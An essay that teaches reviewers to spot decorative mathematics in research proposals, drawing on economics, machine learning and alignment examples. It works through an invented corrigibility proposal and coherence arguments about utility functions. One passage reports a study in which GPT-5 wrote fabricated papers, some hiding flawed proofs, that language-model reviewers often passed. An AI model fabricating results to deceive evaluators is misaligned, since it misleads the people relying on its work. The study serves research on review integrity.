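# Reviewer tests for detecting decorative formalism in research proposals

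## What decorative formalism is, and a sample proposal to test

Research proposals often contain formalism, meaning mathematical symbols, definitions, axioms, and theorems that the researchers have proved or hope to prove. Decorative formalism could be removed or replaced without changing the proposal's claims, predictions or planned work. Formalism is essential if a claim, a calculation or a step of the planned work depends on it. Both terms apply to individual pieces of formalism, so one proposal can contain an essential definition and a decorative theorem.

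The distinction matters a good deal in theoretical AI alignment, which uses mathematics to study how to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend. Applicants in this field often offer definitions and proofs where others would offer experiments, and reviewers have to decide how much weight the mathematics deserves.

A related argument among economists began with Paul Romer's *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), which used "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols so loosely that a claim can change meaning between the two. Dietz Vollrath, another growth economist, described a separate fault, which he called "decorative math". Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a think tank's digest of the debate, gives his example of an economist who adds variable savings rates, labour-supply decisions and households that differ from one another to a simple model. None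 of these additions changes any conclusion, so the reader has more notation to keep track of and learns nothing extra.

### The jobs formalism can do

Formalism is essential when it does a job that prose would do worse or could not do. Five such jobs cover most of what a reviewer will see in a proposal.

One use of formalism is to fix a meaning. In *The Desirability of Formalization in Science* (1968), the philosopher Patrick Suppes recounts that before Andrey Kolmogorov published axioms for probability in 1933, people were confused about even its elementary properties, such as what sort of thing can have a probability. Kolmogorov's axioms were accepted almost at once. They did not settle everything, since some interpretations of them match nobody's intuitions about probability, but later disputes started from a shared and much clearer definition.

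Formalism can also derive a consequence that the author would otherwise have to assume. Suppes showed that the Lorentz transformations, which convert one observer's measurements of space and time into another's in special relativity, follow from a single assumption. The assumption is that unaccelerated observers with identically calibrated instruments agree on a certain measure of distance along unaccelerated paths. It then follows that such observers move at uniform velocity relative to one another, so this doesn't have to be a separate postulate.

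Formalism can also be used to calculate. Romer, for example, calculates the value of the invention of the mobile phone. Suppose the last unit of phone service a person buys is worth 1/√q to that person, where q is the amount bought, and that a unit costs 1 to supply and sells for m times that cost. People buy until 1/√q = m, so q = 1/m². The surplus per person, meaning value to the user minus cost of supply, is 2√q − q, or (2m − 1)/m², and the total surplus for N people is N times that. If a monopoly doubles the price from m = 1 to m = 2, the surplus falls by a quarter. If the market grows from a village of 10² people to a connected world of 10¹⁰, the surplus grows by a factor of 10⁸. We could say without the formula that monopoly and market size both matter, but we need it to see how much larger the effect of market size is.

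A fourth job is to expose a hidden assumption. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) rewrote five classical statistical results in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language). Lean accepts a step only when the user has supplied every condition it needs. Coretto counted 32 conditions with mathematical content, of which the textbooks and papers stated 22 and left 9 implicit. The remaining one had no basis in the sources. A standard proof applied the law of large numbers (the rule that averages settle down as data accumulate) at a randomly chosen point, although the ordinary version of the law covers only a point fixed in advance. The fix was already known, but the usual presentation of the proof doesn't show that it is needed.

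Finally, formalism can shorten the exposition. The economist Alfred Marshall recommended mathematics only for this purpose, as "a shorthand language", in a 1906 letter that appears in Conversable Economist's *Some Thoughts About Economic Exposition in Math and Words* (2018). Shorthand is a borderline case. It is decorative by the strict definition, because an author could always write it out in full, but it saves the reader time. A reviewer has no reason to object to it or to give credit for rigour because of it.

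### Mathiness and the market for lemons

Romer complained that some theoretical papers link their words, symbols and observations too loosely. A good paper ties each important word to a symbol, and the symbol to something a person could observe. Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, where "capital" corresponds to a variable in the equations, and the variable corresponds to figures in the national accounts and to actual machines and buildings. A reader who doubts a sentence about capital knows which equation and which data to check. When the links are loose, an author can prove one thing about the symbol and assert another with the word. Romer's examples of loose links include an input to production called "location", which has no unit of measurement, and a claim that two models are "observationally equivalent", which depends on taking two limits in the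 convenient order.

Romer compares this with a computer program in a later post, *Illustrating Mathiness*. A compiler processes the code, and a person reads the comments beside it. A comment may describe a procedure for finding prime numbers, but nothing ensures that the code carries it out, and someone who can follow only the comments can't tell whether it does.

In *Mathiness and Academic Identity*, Romer argued that economists should use more mathematics, because using it correctly forces them to define their words and keep to the definitions. He was answering the many readers who thought he was attacking mathematics in general. Romer also does not count an unrealistic assumption as mathiness. For example, he thought it was reasonable to investigate Robert Lucas's model in which somebody alive today already possesses every piece of knowledge that anyone will ever have.

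So mathiness and decoration can each occur without the other. A loose passage that the author's conclusion rests on may be mathiness, but it isn't decorative. Vollrath's superfluous additions, on the other hand, may be tightly defined. In practice the two often occur together, and Watson (2015), a political economist, includes both when he describes mathiness as mathematics that is unnecessary for the economic claim or even contradicts it.

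Romer went on to ask what happens to a field in which mathiness becomes common. The reasoning comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers cannot tell sound cars from defective ones ("lemons"), so they will not pay enough to keep the sound cars on the market. For mathematical theory, Romer argues as follows:

1. Telling mathiness from real theory takes work. A reader has to verify that the formal arguments are correct, that the words match the symbols, and that the concepts have implications for measurement.
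2. While mathiness is rare, readers apply a small discount to every article with mathematics in it and still find the checking worth their time.
3. As mathiness spreads, checking wastes their time too often. They stop taking seriously any paper with symbols in it, including the good ones, which they could identify only by doing the work they have given up.
4. Authors who did the hard work of building tight theory no longer gain from it, so they stop. If nobody is checking, they may as well cut corners.
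5. Only mathiness is left, worth little and cheap to produce.

This mechanism is plausible, but Romer's evidence that it had already taken full effect was thin, drawn from a handful of papers, mostly on growth theory. In the most telling case, the authors kept a claim after Romer and others had explained the problem with it, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper anyway. Joshua Gans, another economist in Bruegel's digest, replied that it was worth testing whether mathiness was becoming pervasive, since anecdotes could not show it.

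The first step has also changed since 2015. Software can now check whether a formal argument is correct, and AI systems can write proofs that pass. The effort needed to produce a correct proof is falling toward zero, according to Lehalle (2026) in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, and automated submissions have so overwhelmed mathematics journals that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. A proof assistant does not check whether the formal statement matches the author's words or was worth proving, and Coretto argues that people still have to make these judgements. This probably makes the lemons problem worse, because correct mathematics is now easy to produce, while the checks that separate theory from mathiness still take a reader's time.

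### From economics to machine learning

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) took up Romer's term "mathiness" in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a paper for a debate workshop at a machine learning conference. They list it as one of four bad habits in the field and define it as mathematics that obfuscates or impresses rather than clarifies. They quote Romer on slippage and add that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and that an appearance of technical depth makes weak arguments in the prose seem stronger.

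They describe several forms. One is the spurious theorem, which does not support the paper's main claim. Another is the claim that is neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. Yann Dauphin and colleagues, arguing about why neural networks are hard to train, cited a physics paper for the statement that in high dimensions all local minima are likely to have an error close to the best possible. (A local minimum is a setting of the network that no small change improves.) This sounds like a theorem, but nobody had stated it as one, so a reader could not tell whether the difference from the best possible error vanishes as the dimension grows or is merely small in typical cases. The last form is the passing appeal to a famous result of doubtful relevance. Authors often cite the "no free lunch" theorem to excuse methods without guarantees, although the theorem does not rule out methods that have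 them.

Romer blamed a campaign of academic politics by a faction that was losing an argument. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect more ordinary causes, including a fast-growing field and too few experienced reviewers, and they admit to examples in their own papers. Romer expects readers to end up ignoring anything with symbols in it, whereas Lipton and Steinhardt worry about reviewers who reward it. In both accounts, readers do not check the formalism. The pressure on readers has since grown. The NeurIPS conference accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and now accepts about 4,500, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

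### Why proposals are harder to judge than papers

Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working. This is a good question, but it is easier to answer for a finished paper than for a proposal, because a paper contains the theorem and its proof. Most machine learning papers also report an experiment, which can show whether the algorithm works regardless of the theorem's merits.

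The theorems in a proposal have often not been proved yet. The reviewer may see a statement without a proof, or only a promise to prove "convergence results", and must guess whether anyone would use the results. In theoretical alignment, there may also be no experiment that could show that the formalism fails to describe its subject, because much of the work concerns idealised agents or systems that nobody has built.

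Reviewers in this position rely on proxies. The LessWrong post *Which AI Safety Research Agendas Are the Most Promising* calls "good math" the best high-level proxy for deep and durable ideas in alignment. It concedes in a footnote that telling good mathematics from bad is tricky and requires a strong inside view, meaning a detailed understanding of one's own. A reviewer who lacks that understanding can tell only that a proposal contains mathematics. In *Does anyone's full-time job include reading and understanding...*, an online discussion of who reads formal alignment research, one commenter says that adding "mathematical gloss" to concepts from machine learning and psychology confuses people more often than it enlightens them. Both opinions could well be right, since only the first is about good mathematics.

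Replying to Vollrath in *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer proposes that economists presume a paper needs no mathematical theory unless the author shows what the mathematics adds. The mathematics must also be transparent enough for a reader to spot-check the words against it. Putting the burden of proof on the author suits funding decisions, where the applicant is already asking the reviewer for something.

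The rule disfavours people who build general tools before anyone knows what the tools are for, as Romer openly accepts. Romer thinks economics has plenty of tools by now, but grants that such work was once very valuable, when Kenneth Arrow, Gérard Debreu and Lionel McKenzie formalised general equilibrium. Alignment researchers can fairly reply that their field is closer to that earlier stage. A milder rule would meet this objection by asking applicants to name the job their formalism is for, without requiring them to show in advance that it will succeed.

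### Decoration is neither error nor dishonesty

A proof can be wrong and still be essential to a paper's argument. In a 2009 paper by Lucas, a proof needed the fraction α/γ to be less than 1. The same page gave the equation γ = αγ/(γ + δ), with all three quantities positive. Dividing both sides by γ and rearranging gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ is greater than 1 and the proof fails. The error mattered because the argument depended on that step. Romer, who recounts it, says such oversights are distressingly easy to make and are no sign of mathiness.

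A correct statement can be decorative. In a problem with p variables, Coretto first wrote one of the five results as a claim that there exists a constant c₁ such that the probability of a condition failing is at most c₁/p. Since p was fixed and c₁ was free, one could set c₁ = p, which gives a bound of 1 that holds for any probability. A proof of the statement would have passed the checker. Coretto noticed the problem only by reading the statement, and rewrote the theorem with the constants fixed in advance. Formalism can also be both wrong and decorative. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is the convergence theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The paper perhaps did not need the theorem, and the proof later turned out to be incorrect.

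Whether decoration is dishonest is a separate question, and Romer has not been entirely consistent about it. In the 2015 paper, Romer compares the presentation of an economic model to a card trick in which "there is no intent to deceive because no one takes it seriously". Two years later, Romer wrote that the deep problem is intent, not ability or skill. Conversable Economist quibbles with that rule because many people who communicate badly have not put in the effort or lack the skill. Lipton and Steinhardt's confessions fit this milder explanation. Some applicants will have added a theorem because they thought reviewers wanted one, and others will believe it does something useful. A reviewer has only the text, which is enough to judge whether a piece of formalism does a job but rarely enough to judge why the applicant included it.

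### The sample proposal

The following proposal is invented. It is short enough to examine symbol by symbol.

> Let H be human values, and let A_t be the AI's values after t corrections. The AI's misalignment after t corrections is M(t) = d(H, A_t), where d is a distance. **Definition.** An AI is corrigible if M(t+1) ≤ M(t) for every t. **Theorem 1.** If every correction gives M(t+1) ≤ c·M(t) for a fixed c below 1, then M(t) tends to 0. **Work plan.** People will correct a model every week for a year.

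A distance is a rule that assigns a non-negative number to how far apart two things are. The applicant does not specify which rule d is. In alignment research, a "corrigible" AI is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The proof of Theorem 1 applies the inequality repeatedly to get M(1) ≤ c·M(0), M(2) ≤ c²·M(0), and in general M(t) ≤ cᵗ·M(0). Because c is below 1, this bound shrinks toward 0 as t grows.

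A reviewer can put five tests to a proposal like this one:

- Does the notation rule anything out? The reviewer looks for a possible state of affairs that would make the formal statement false.
- Does the argument survive with the mathematics deleted? The reviewer strikes out the symbols, restates the argument in plain words and notes what has gone missing.
- Are the results used later? The reviewer traces each definition and theorem forward to a claim or a planned task that depends on it.
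- Can the formalism be worked out on a toy case? The reviewer gives every symbol a value in a small, fully specified example and tries to calculate the claim.
- Does the formal object match the concept it is named after? The reviewer looks for cases where the formal definition and the everyday concept give different verdicts.

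## Evidence that mathematics sways reviewers

Many machine learning researchers believe that reviewers reward equations. Early in Zachary Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc told Lipton that a paper needed more equations. Lipton and Steinhardt write that the postdoc was soberly describing how reviewing works, not endorsing it. They think more equations tend to convince reviewers that a paper has technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher. *From Zero to Hero* (2023), a parody, offers a program that complicates the equations in any manuscript to get it accepted at a top conference.

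Advice and jokes show what authors expect of reviewers, but the authors could be wrong. An experiment in social science tested more directly whether mathematics sways reviewers.

### Eriksson's experiment

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked whether people rate research more highly when it contains meaningless mathematics. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and had the impression that social scientists sometimes used mathematics to make a paper look impressive.

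Eriksson recruited 200 American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them 50 cents each for about five minutes' work. All had a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88%, a PhD for the rest) and some experience of reading research reports. Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and scored the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants.

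Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation with symbols such as T₀ and f, adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Half of the participants saw the extra sentence in the foraging abstract and half saw it in the other.

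The outcome was each person's score for the abstract with the equation minus their score for the abstract without it. If people preferred the foraging paper regardless of the equation, that preference would raise the difference for one half of the sample and lower it for the other, so it would roughly cancel out in the average. The 95% intervals below follow from the standard deviations Eriksson reports.

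| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings modestly overall, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. As Eriksson had predicted, the gain depended on the participant's field (p = 0.006). It was 7.9 points larger among people from the humanities and social sciences than among people from technical fields, with an interval from about 1 to 14 points. The two groups probably differ, but the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

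Eriksson counts medicine among the fields that showed no effect, but the experiment included only 16 people from medicine, too few to detect an effect as large as the one in the humanities. The evidence is better for technical fields, where the result makes an average gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. The equation swayed the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, at least as much as it swayed those who had read 10 to 100.

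Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training protects people from being swayed by mathematics, and the groups may differ in other ways. A 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, which Eriksson cites, fits the idea that expertise helps. Non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not.

Eriksson also did not test a meaningless sentence without an equation, so some of the gain may have come from the promise of a "mathematical model" rather than from the symbols. Readers raised other objections in the comments on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*. One blamed the low pay. Another noted that abstracts often advertise a result without explaining it, so a participant could reasonably assume that the full paper would make sense of the model. A third thought that participants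 should refuse to rate abstracts from unfamiliar fields, and assumed that Eriksson had not given them that option.

The low pay seems the weakest of these objections, because the technical participants earned the same 50 cents and were not swayed. The other two matter more for reviewers, who have the whole text and can often pass it to someone better qualified. Liberman, who wrote the post, took the experiment to show only that irrelevant mathematics can sometimes impress readers who don't understand it, and it can support little more than that.

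### Equations can also put readers off

In biology, papers with many equations seem to be cited less, though we might expect the opposite if equations impress people. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, then looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper by 2011. After allowing for length and journal, they found 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text (95% interval 8% to 43% fewer).

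Most of the loss came from nontheoretical papers, which cited the work 35% less for each extra equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers showed no clear drop. Equations in an appendix had no detectable effect, although the interval is wide enough to include a large loss or a large gain. Fawcett and Higginson recommended adding more explanation between equations or moving some of them to an appendix.

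Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected that a correlation does not show that the equations caused the low citation counts, and that people widely cite works they misunderstand. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data, letting the effect differ between journals, and found that citations rose with the density of equations in *The American Naturalist*, which tends to publish more theory. Gibbons also suggested that biologists may be less interested in theory than in experiments. Citation data can't separate this from a dislike of equations unless someone measures a paper's theoretical content independently.

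In *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, Chitnis and Smith (2012) blamed the readers. They had once described a model of malaria immunity only in analogies and could not later formalize it, which made it almost useless for further work. They also warned that reviewers are less likely to check equations in an appendix. Fawcett and Higginson (2012) concede part of this in the title of their *Reply to Chitnis and Smith, Fernandes, Gibbons, and Kane*, which calls for "more explanation, not fewer equations".

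The effect may also be weaker in fields where everyone learns mathematics. According to Physics World, *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?* (Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas, 2015) found no evidence of it in 1,000 papers from *Physical Review Letters*. The biologists Higginson and Fawcett disputed this in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016), and Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas answered in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016) that the data are too noisy to establish a clear correlation. None of these papers showed that equations attract citations from physicists.

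Researchers have also measured whether equations help people use machine learning papers. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) found that papers with more equations per page were harder to reproduce, either because the equations made them harder to read or because their algorithms were more complex. A later analysis, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), found a nonlinear relationship. Having no equations was bad for reproducibility, and having up to five per page went with faster reproduction. This suggests that reviewers should not treat a low equation count as a virtue either.

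All of this is consistent with Eriksson. A biologist can choose not to cite a paper that is hard to read, but a reviewer has to score it. The same person might well give a paper a high score for mathematics that they would never try to use.

### Acceptance at machine learning conferences

Lipton's postdoc was talking about conference reviewers, and there is some evidence on what they accept. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) mainly trained AI models to predict whether a paper would get into a conference. They also fitted a simpler statistical model to countable features of each paper, such as its length and the number of mathematical expressions per 1,000 words. They did this for 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and for about 83,000 preprints in the format of various conferences.

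Their results support the postdoc only weakly. With the other features held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in mathematical notation raised the odds of acceptance by about 6% at ICLR and 21% among the preprints. For words such as "Theorem", "Lemma" and "Proof", the figures were 3% and 6%. The same increase in paper length (on a logarithmic scale) raised the odds by about 60% in both sets.

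The 21% figure is also the less reliable of the two estimates for notation. Konan and colleagues had no rejection records for the preprints, so they counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but did not appear in the proceedings, though some of these papers may never have been submitted. Authors often uploaded accepted preprints after review, so they could have added mathematics in response to reviewers. Even the ICLR figure is only a correlation, and reviewers may have preferred the more mathematical papers because their ideas were better.

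Review scores from ACL 2017, a conference on language processing, suggest that reviewers may give little weight to whether work is correct. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, compared reviewers' overall recommendations with their scores for separate qualities. The recommendation had a correlation of 0.59 with "substance", meaning the amount of work rather than its quality, and 0.01 with soundness. The sample was small (275 reviews of 137 papers) and covered only authors and reviewers who agreed to take part. But if reviewers generally behave like this, an applicant could gain from formalism that looks like a lot of work, whether or not it is sound.

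### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now get help from language models, so it matters whether the models can detect unsound work. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write AI research papers with invented results and no real experiments. They tried five ways of making the papers persuasive. One was to include a theorem whose rigorous-looking proof concealed a subtle gap. The other four were to claim huge improvements, choose only flattering comparisons, add elaborate statistics, and polish the presentation.

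Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed every paper, and Jiang and colleagues averaged their scores. To set two pass marks, they ran the same models on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They chose the stricter mark to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The more lenient mark was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

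Papers with the concealed gap passed the stricter mark 35.4% of the time and the lenient one 53.5%. Papers claiming huge improvements passed most often, at 67% and 82%. At least one of the three models raised an integrity concern about 34.1% of the papers with a flawed proof, but when o3 raised one about these papers, it still gave an acceptance-level score 40.9% of the time.

The models were poor at rejecting fabricated work, but it is less clear that the mathematics was the reason. Jiang and colleagues did not test fabricated papers without any of the five strategies, so there is no baseline for measuring the theorem's effect. Papers with polished presentation passed the stricter mark more often (44%) than those with a flawed proof, which suggests that adding a theorem was not an especially effective strategy.

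Asking the models to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. In a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 told them apart 67% of the time when it looked for fabrication as part of a review, and the other two models did no better than chance. The share of papers that passed the stricter mark rose from 28% to 44% when the instructions included this check. The reviewing models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and AI has since become much better at mathematics, so a current model might find the gap in the proof.

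### Formal text is now cheap to produce

The same progress has made formal papers easier to write. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI tools increasingly produce, with almost no human help, work comparable in quality to papers at major conferences in theoretical computer science. The organisers of STOC, one of those conferences, changed their rules for 2027 as a result.

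STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the committee's reasons. AI has made it much easier to write papers that advance or even solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee expected too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own results. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without rules to curb the growth. It therefore now allows each author at most five submissions.

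Authors must also make their submissions public under their own names. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose any substantive use. The most unusual rule is that every submission must include a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work.

According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover why the problem matters, the intuition behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear on screen and give the talk. The video can't supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. So a committee of theorists, who are as well placed as anyone to judge a proof, no longer treats a good proof as enough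 evidence that the authors understand it.

### How far this applies to expert reviewers of proposals

None of these studies observed experts judging research proposals. The most reassuring result is that Eriksson's technical participants were not swayed, but their task was easy in one respect. A formula about reaction times is irrelevant to an abstract about food sharing, and anyone who tries to match the symbols to the words will notice. Decorative formalism in an alignment proposal is usually on topic. In the sample proposal, the symbols refer to human values and the AI's values, and the proof of Theorem 1 is correct, so a mathematician could check every line without asking whether the proof helps the project.

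Many funding panels also include people from different fields. Eriksson's results suggest that some of them may give credit for mathematics they can't follow, while the citation data suggest that others may lose interest when they reach it. These errors needn't cancel out, since they may affect different proposals. An undeserved five points out of 100 could decide between two proposals close to the cut-off, though it would not get a bad one funded.

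Formalism is worth examining even if it never fools expert reviewers. A correct theorem used to be fairly good evidence of an applicant's mathematical skill, because few people could write one. It is weaker evidence today because applicants can get theorems from AI systems. A correct theorem also never showed that the proposal needed it.

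## Does the notation rule anything out?

A statement that would be true however things turned out gives a reviewer no information. This problem is obvious in "The AI will either improve or not improve" but much harder to see in a statement full of symbols. To check for it, the reviewer can apply the exclusion test, which means trying to describe a possible outcome that would make the formal statement false.

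### How to run the test

A theorem with a correct proof can't be false, so there is no point in asking what would refute it. The reviewer should instead test the claims the applicant makes when applying it. For example, if an applicant has proved that any AI with a certain property is safe, the claim that could be false is that some actual AI has the property.

1. Write down the claim about AI systems that the applicant would make using the formalism, such as "this AI is corrigible".
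2. List what the claim allows, starting with cases that would embarrass the applicant. For a definition of safety, try an obviously unsafe system.
3. Describe one possible outcome that the claim forbids, in enough detail that two observers would agree on whether it had happened.
4. Look for anything the applicant has left open, such as an unspecified function or a constant that merely "exists". Ask whether someone who already knew the outcome could choose it to make the claim true.

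The last step identifies statements that look restrictive but aren't, because of the order in which values are chosen. Coretto's first bound, whose constant c₁ could be chosen freely, had this fault.

A formula with an open quantity can still make predictions. A physicist who measures the strength of gravity with one falling object can't count that result as a prediction, but can use the same value to predict how every other object falls. An open quantity becomes a problem when the applicant can choose a new value for each case.

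The test has three possible results. The claim may rule out an outcome that matters to the project and could really happen. It may rule out only something irrelevant, such as a coincidence that nobody expects. Or it may rule out nothing, which makes it vacuous. A claim that rules out only irrelevant outcomes has some content, but it is hardly more useful to the project than a vacuous one.

### The free distance in the sample proposal

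The sample proposal calls an AI corrigible if its distance from human values never increases, but the applicant hasn't said how to measure that distance. Someone who has already watched the AI can therefore pick a measure that gives the verdict they want.

A distance must be zero from a point to itself, positive between different points, and the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

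Suppose that the AI's values A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on all differ from one another and from H. Choose any c between 0 and 1, and set

d(H, A_t) = cᵗ, and d(A_s, A_t) = cˢ + cᵗ when s and t differ.

This works like a railway on which every line ends at a central station, H, so that a trip between any two other stations goes through the centre. The triangle inequality holds for every kind of detour:

- Going from A_s to A_t through H takes cˢ + cᵗ, which equals the direct distance.
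- Going from A_s to A_t through some other A_r takes cˢ + 2cʳ + cᵗ, which is longer.
- Going from H to A_t through A_s takes 2cˢ + cᵗ, which is longer than cᵗ.

So d is a proper distance. The misalignment M(t) is now cᵗ, so M(t+1) = c·M(t) after every correction. Theorem 1's condition holds, the AI is corrigible, and its misalignment tends to 0. None of this depends on what the AI did, so it would all still hold if the AI had become more deceptive every week.

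The check only required the numbers cᵗ to be positive, so we can replace them with c⁻ᵗ and still have a distance. If c is 1/2, the misalignment becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the same AI, with the same history, now moves further from human values after every correction.

With d left open, the definition rules out only an AI that reaches exactly human values and later leaves them, because its misalignment would rise from 0 to a positive number under any distance. Theorem 1's condition also rules out an AI that, before reaching H, returns to values it had earlier or keeps exactly the same values after a correction. Ignoring a correction is a relevant failure, but almost any change to the AI's values would satisfy the condition, including a change for the worse, so the claim excludes very little that anyone is worried about.

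Now suppose the applicant fixes d as the share of 100 preset two-option test questions on which the AI and a human panel disagree. The panel answers once, before the project starts. H now stands for the panel's answers, and A_t for the AI's answers after t corrections. If the AI disagrees with the panel on 12 questions one week and 15 the next, it is not corrigible, and nobody can defend the claim by switching to another distance.

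Theorem 1's condition becomes quite demanding. If c is 0.9, an AI that starts with 20 disagreements can have at most 18 after one correction and 16 after two. Disagreements come in whole numbers, so the AI must reach zero by the 15th correction. The work plan has one correction a week, so the applicant would know within four months whether the condition had held. Even if c had no specified value, the number of disagreements would have to fall after every correction until none were left.

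This version may rule out too much. Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again, so a single extra disagreement may be noise. To allow for this, the applicant could state in advance how large an increase in disagreements would count. Whether 100 choices can represent human values is a separate, hard question.

The applicant could also leave d open but require the same distance for every AI in the project, which would already rule some cases out. Suppose a correction moves one AI from values X to different values Y, and moves another from Y to X. No single distance can satisfy Theorem 1's condition for both AIs, because X and Y would each have to be closer to H than the other.

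### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

An argument about AI risk had the same problem with a free function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. An expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. According to coherence arguments, an agent that doesn't behave like this will end up worse off by its own standards. For example, if an agent would pay a little to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, a trader can charge it for all three swaps and leave it with A again and less money.

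Some people concluded that a very capable AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous to us. In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion doesn't follow, because utility can depend on whole histories.

For any agent, let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if a is the action the agent would take after h and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps the agent scores 100, and an agent that acts differently at any point scores less. So the original agent maximises U whatever it does, even if it is a robot that only twitches on the floor. If some actions end the run early, U must also be 0 at every step after the first departure from the original agent's behaviour. Otherwise an agent could gain by departing once and staying in the run for longer.

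The claim that "the AI will maximise some utility function over histories" therefore rules out no behaviour, and it can't by itself show that AI is dangerous. An argument for danger needs a further premise about what AI systems will care about. Shah thought there were reasons to accept one, such as people wanting AI systems that achieve goals, and did not conclude that AI is safe.

Defenders of coherence arguments have replied in two ways. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) argue that coherence concerns utility over a specific kind of thing. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world, each action determines the next state, and the agent cares only about the final state. Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in X, it ends in X when it could have ended in Y, so if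 it is maximising utility, X must be worth at least as much to it as Y. If it starts in Y, the same reasoning shows that Y is worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair of states, so the agent can be a utility maximiser only if it values all final states equally.

The claim "this agent maximises a utility function over final states" therefore rules out a behaviour, except in the trivial case of indifference. The theorem extends this to all agents whose conflicting choices link every final state to every other. In an approximate version of the theorem, conflicting choices show that two states are nearly equal in value.

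The exclusion disappears if the agent can also value what happens along the way. We can then reward whatever it does at each step by enough to outweigh everything later. Wentworth and Lorell say so themselves, so their disagreement with Shah is not about the mathematics. They think most people who raise the objection misunderstand coherence, but they exempt Shah, who was using the objection to make a different point.

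Their reply shows how to give the claim content by fixing in advance what the utility is about. It doesn't show that a real AI would care mainly about final states, which is the premise Shah said was missing. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and the proof fails without that assumption.

Grace (2021) instead argues, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that a constraint can matter by making some behaviour less likely, even if it rules nothing out. Coherence can also rule out a combination of behaviour and inner preferences without ruling out either alone. In Grace's example, a shopping assistant takes out a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week for no more than it had at $5.

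An observer can always find a utility function that fits these purchases, such as one in which the assistant enjoys talking to gym salespeople. But suppose the assistant only wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two inconsistently across decisions. It then has a reason to change its preferences, which will probably change its behaviour.

Grace's first point shows a limit of the exclusion test. The claim that a coin is fair does not rule out 100 heads in a row, so a reviewer who accepted only strict exclusions would have to dismiss the claim. It is better to ask what the claim rules out or makes much less likely. The applicant still has to name such an outcome. Grace guesses that pressure toward coherence makes AI systems more goal-directed, but admits that we don't know how strong the pressure is and notes that it has not made humans coherent. Until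 someone estimates its strength, almost any observation would fit the guess.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

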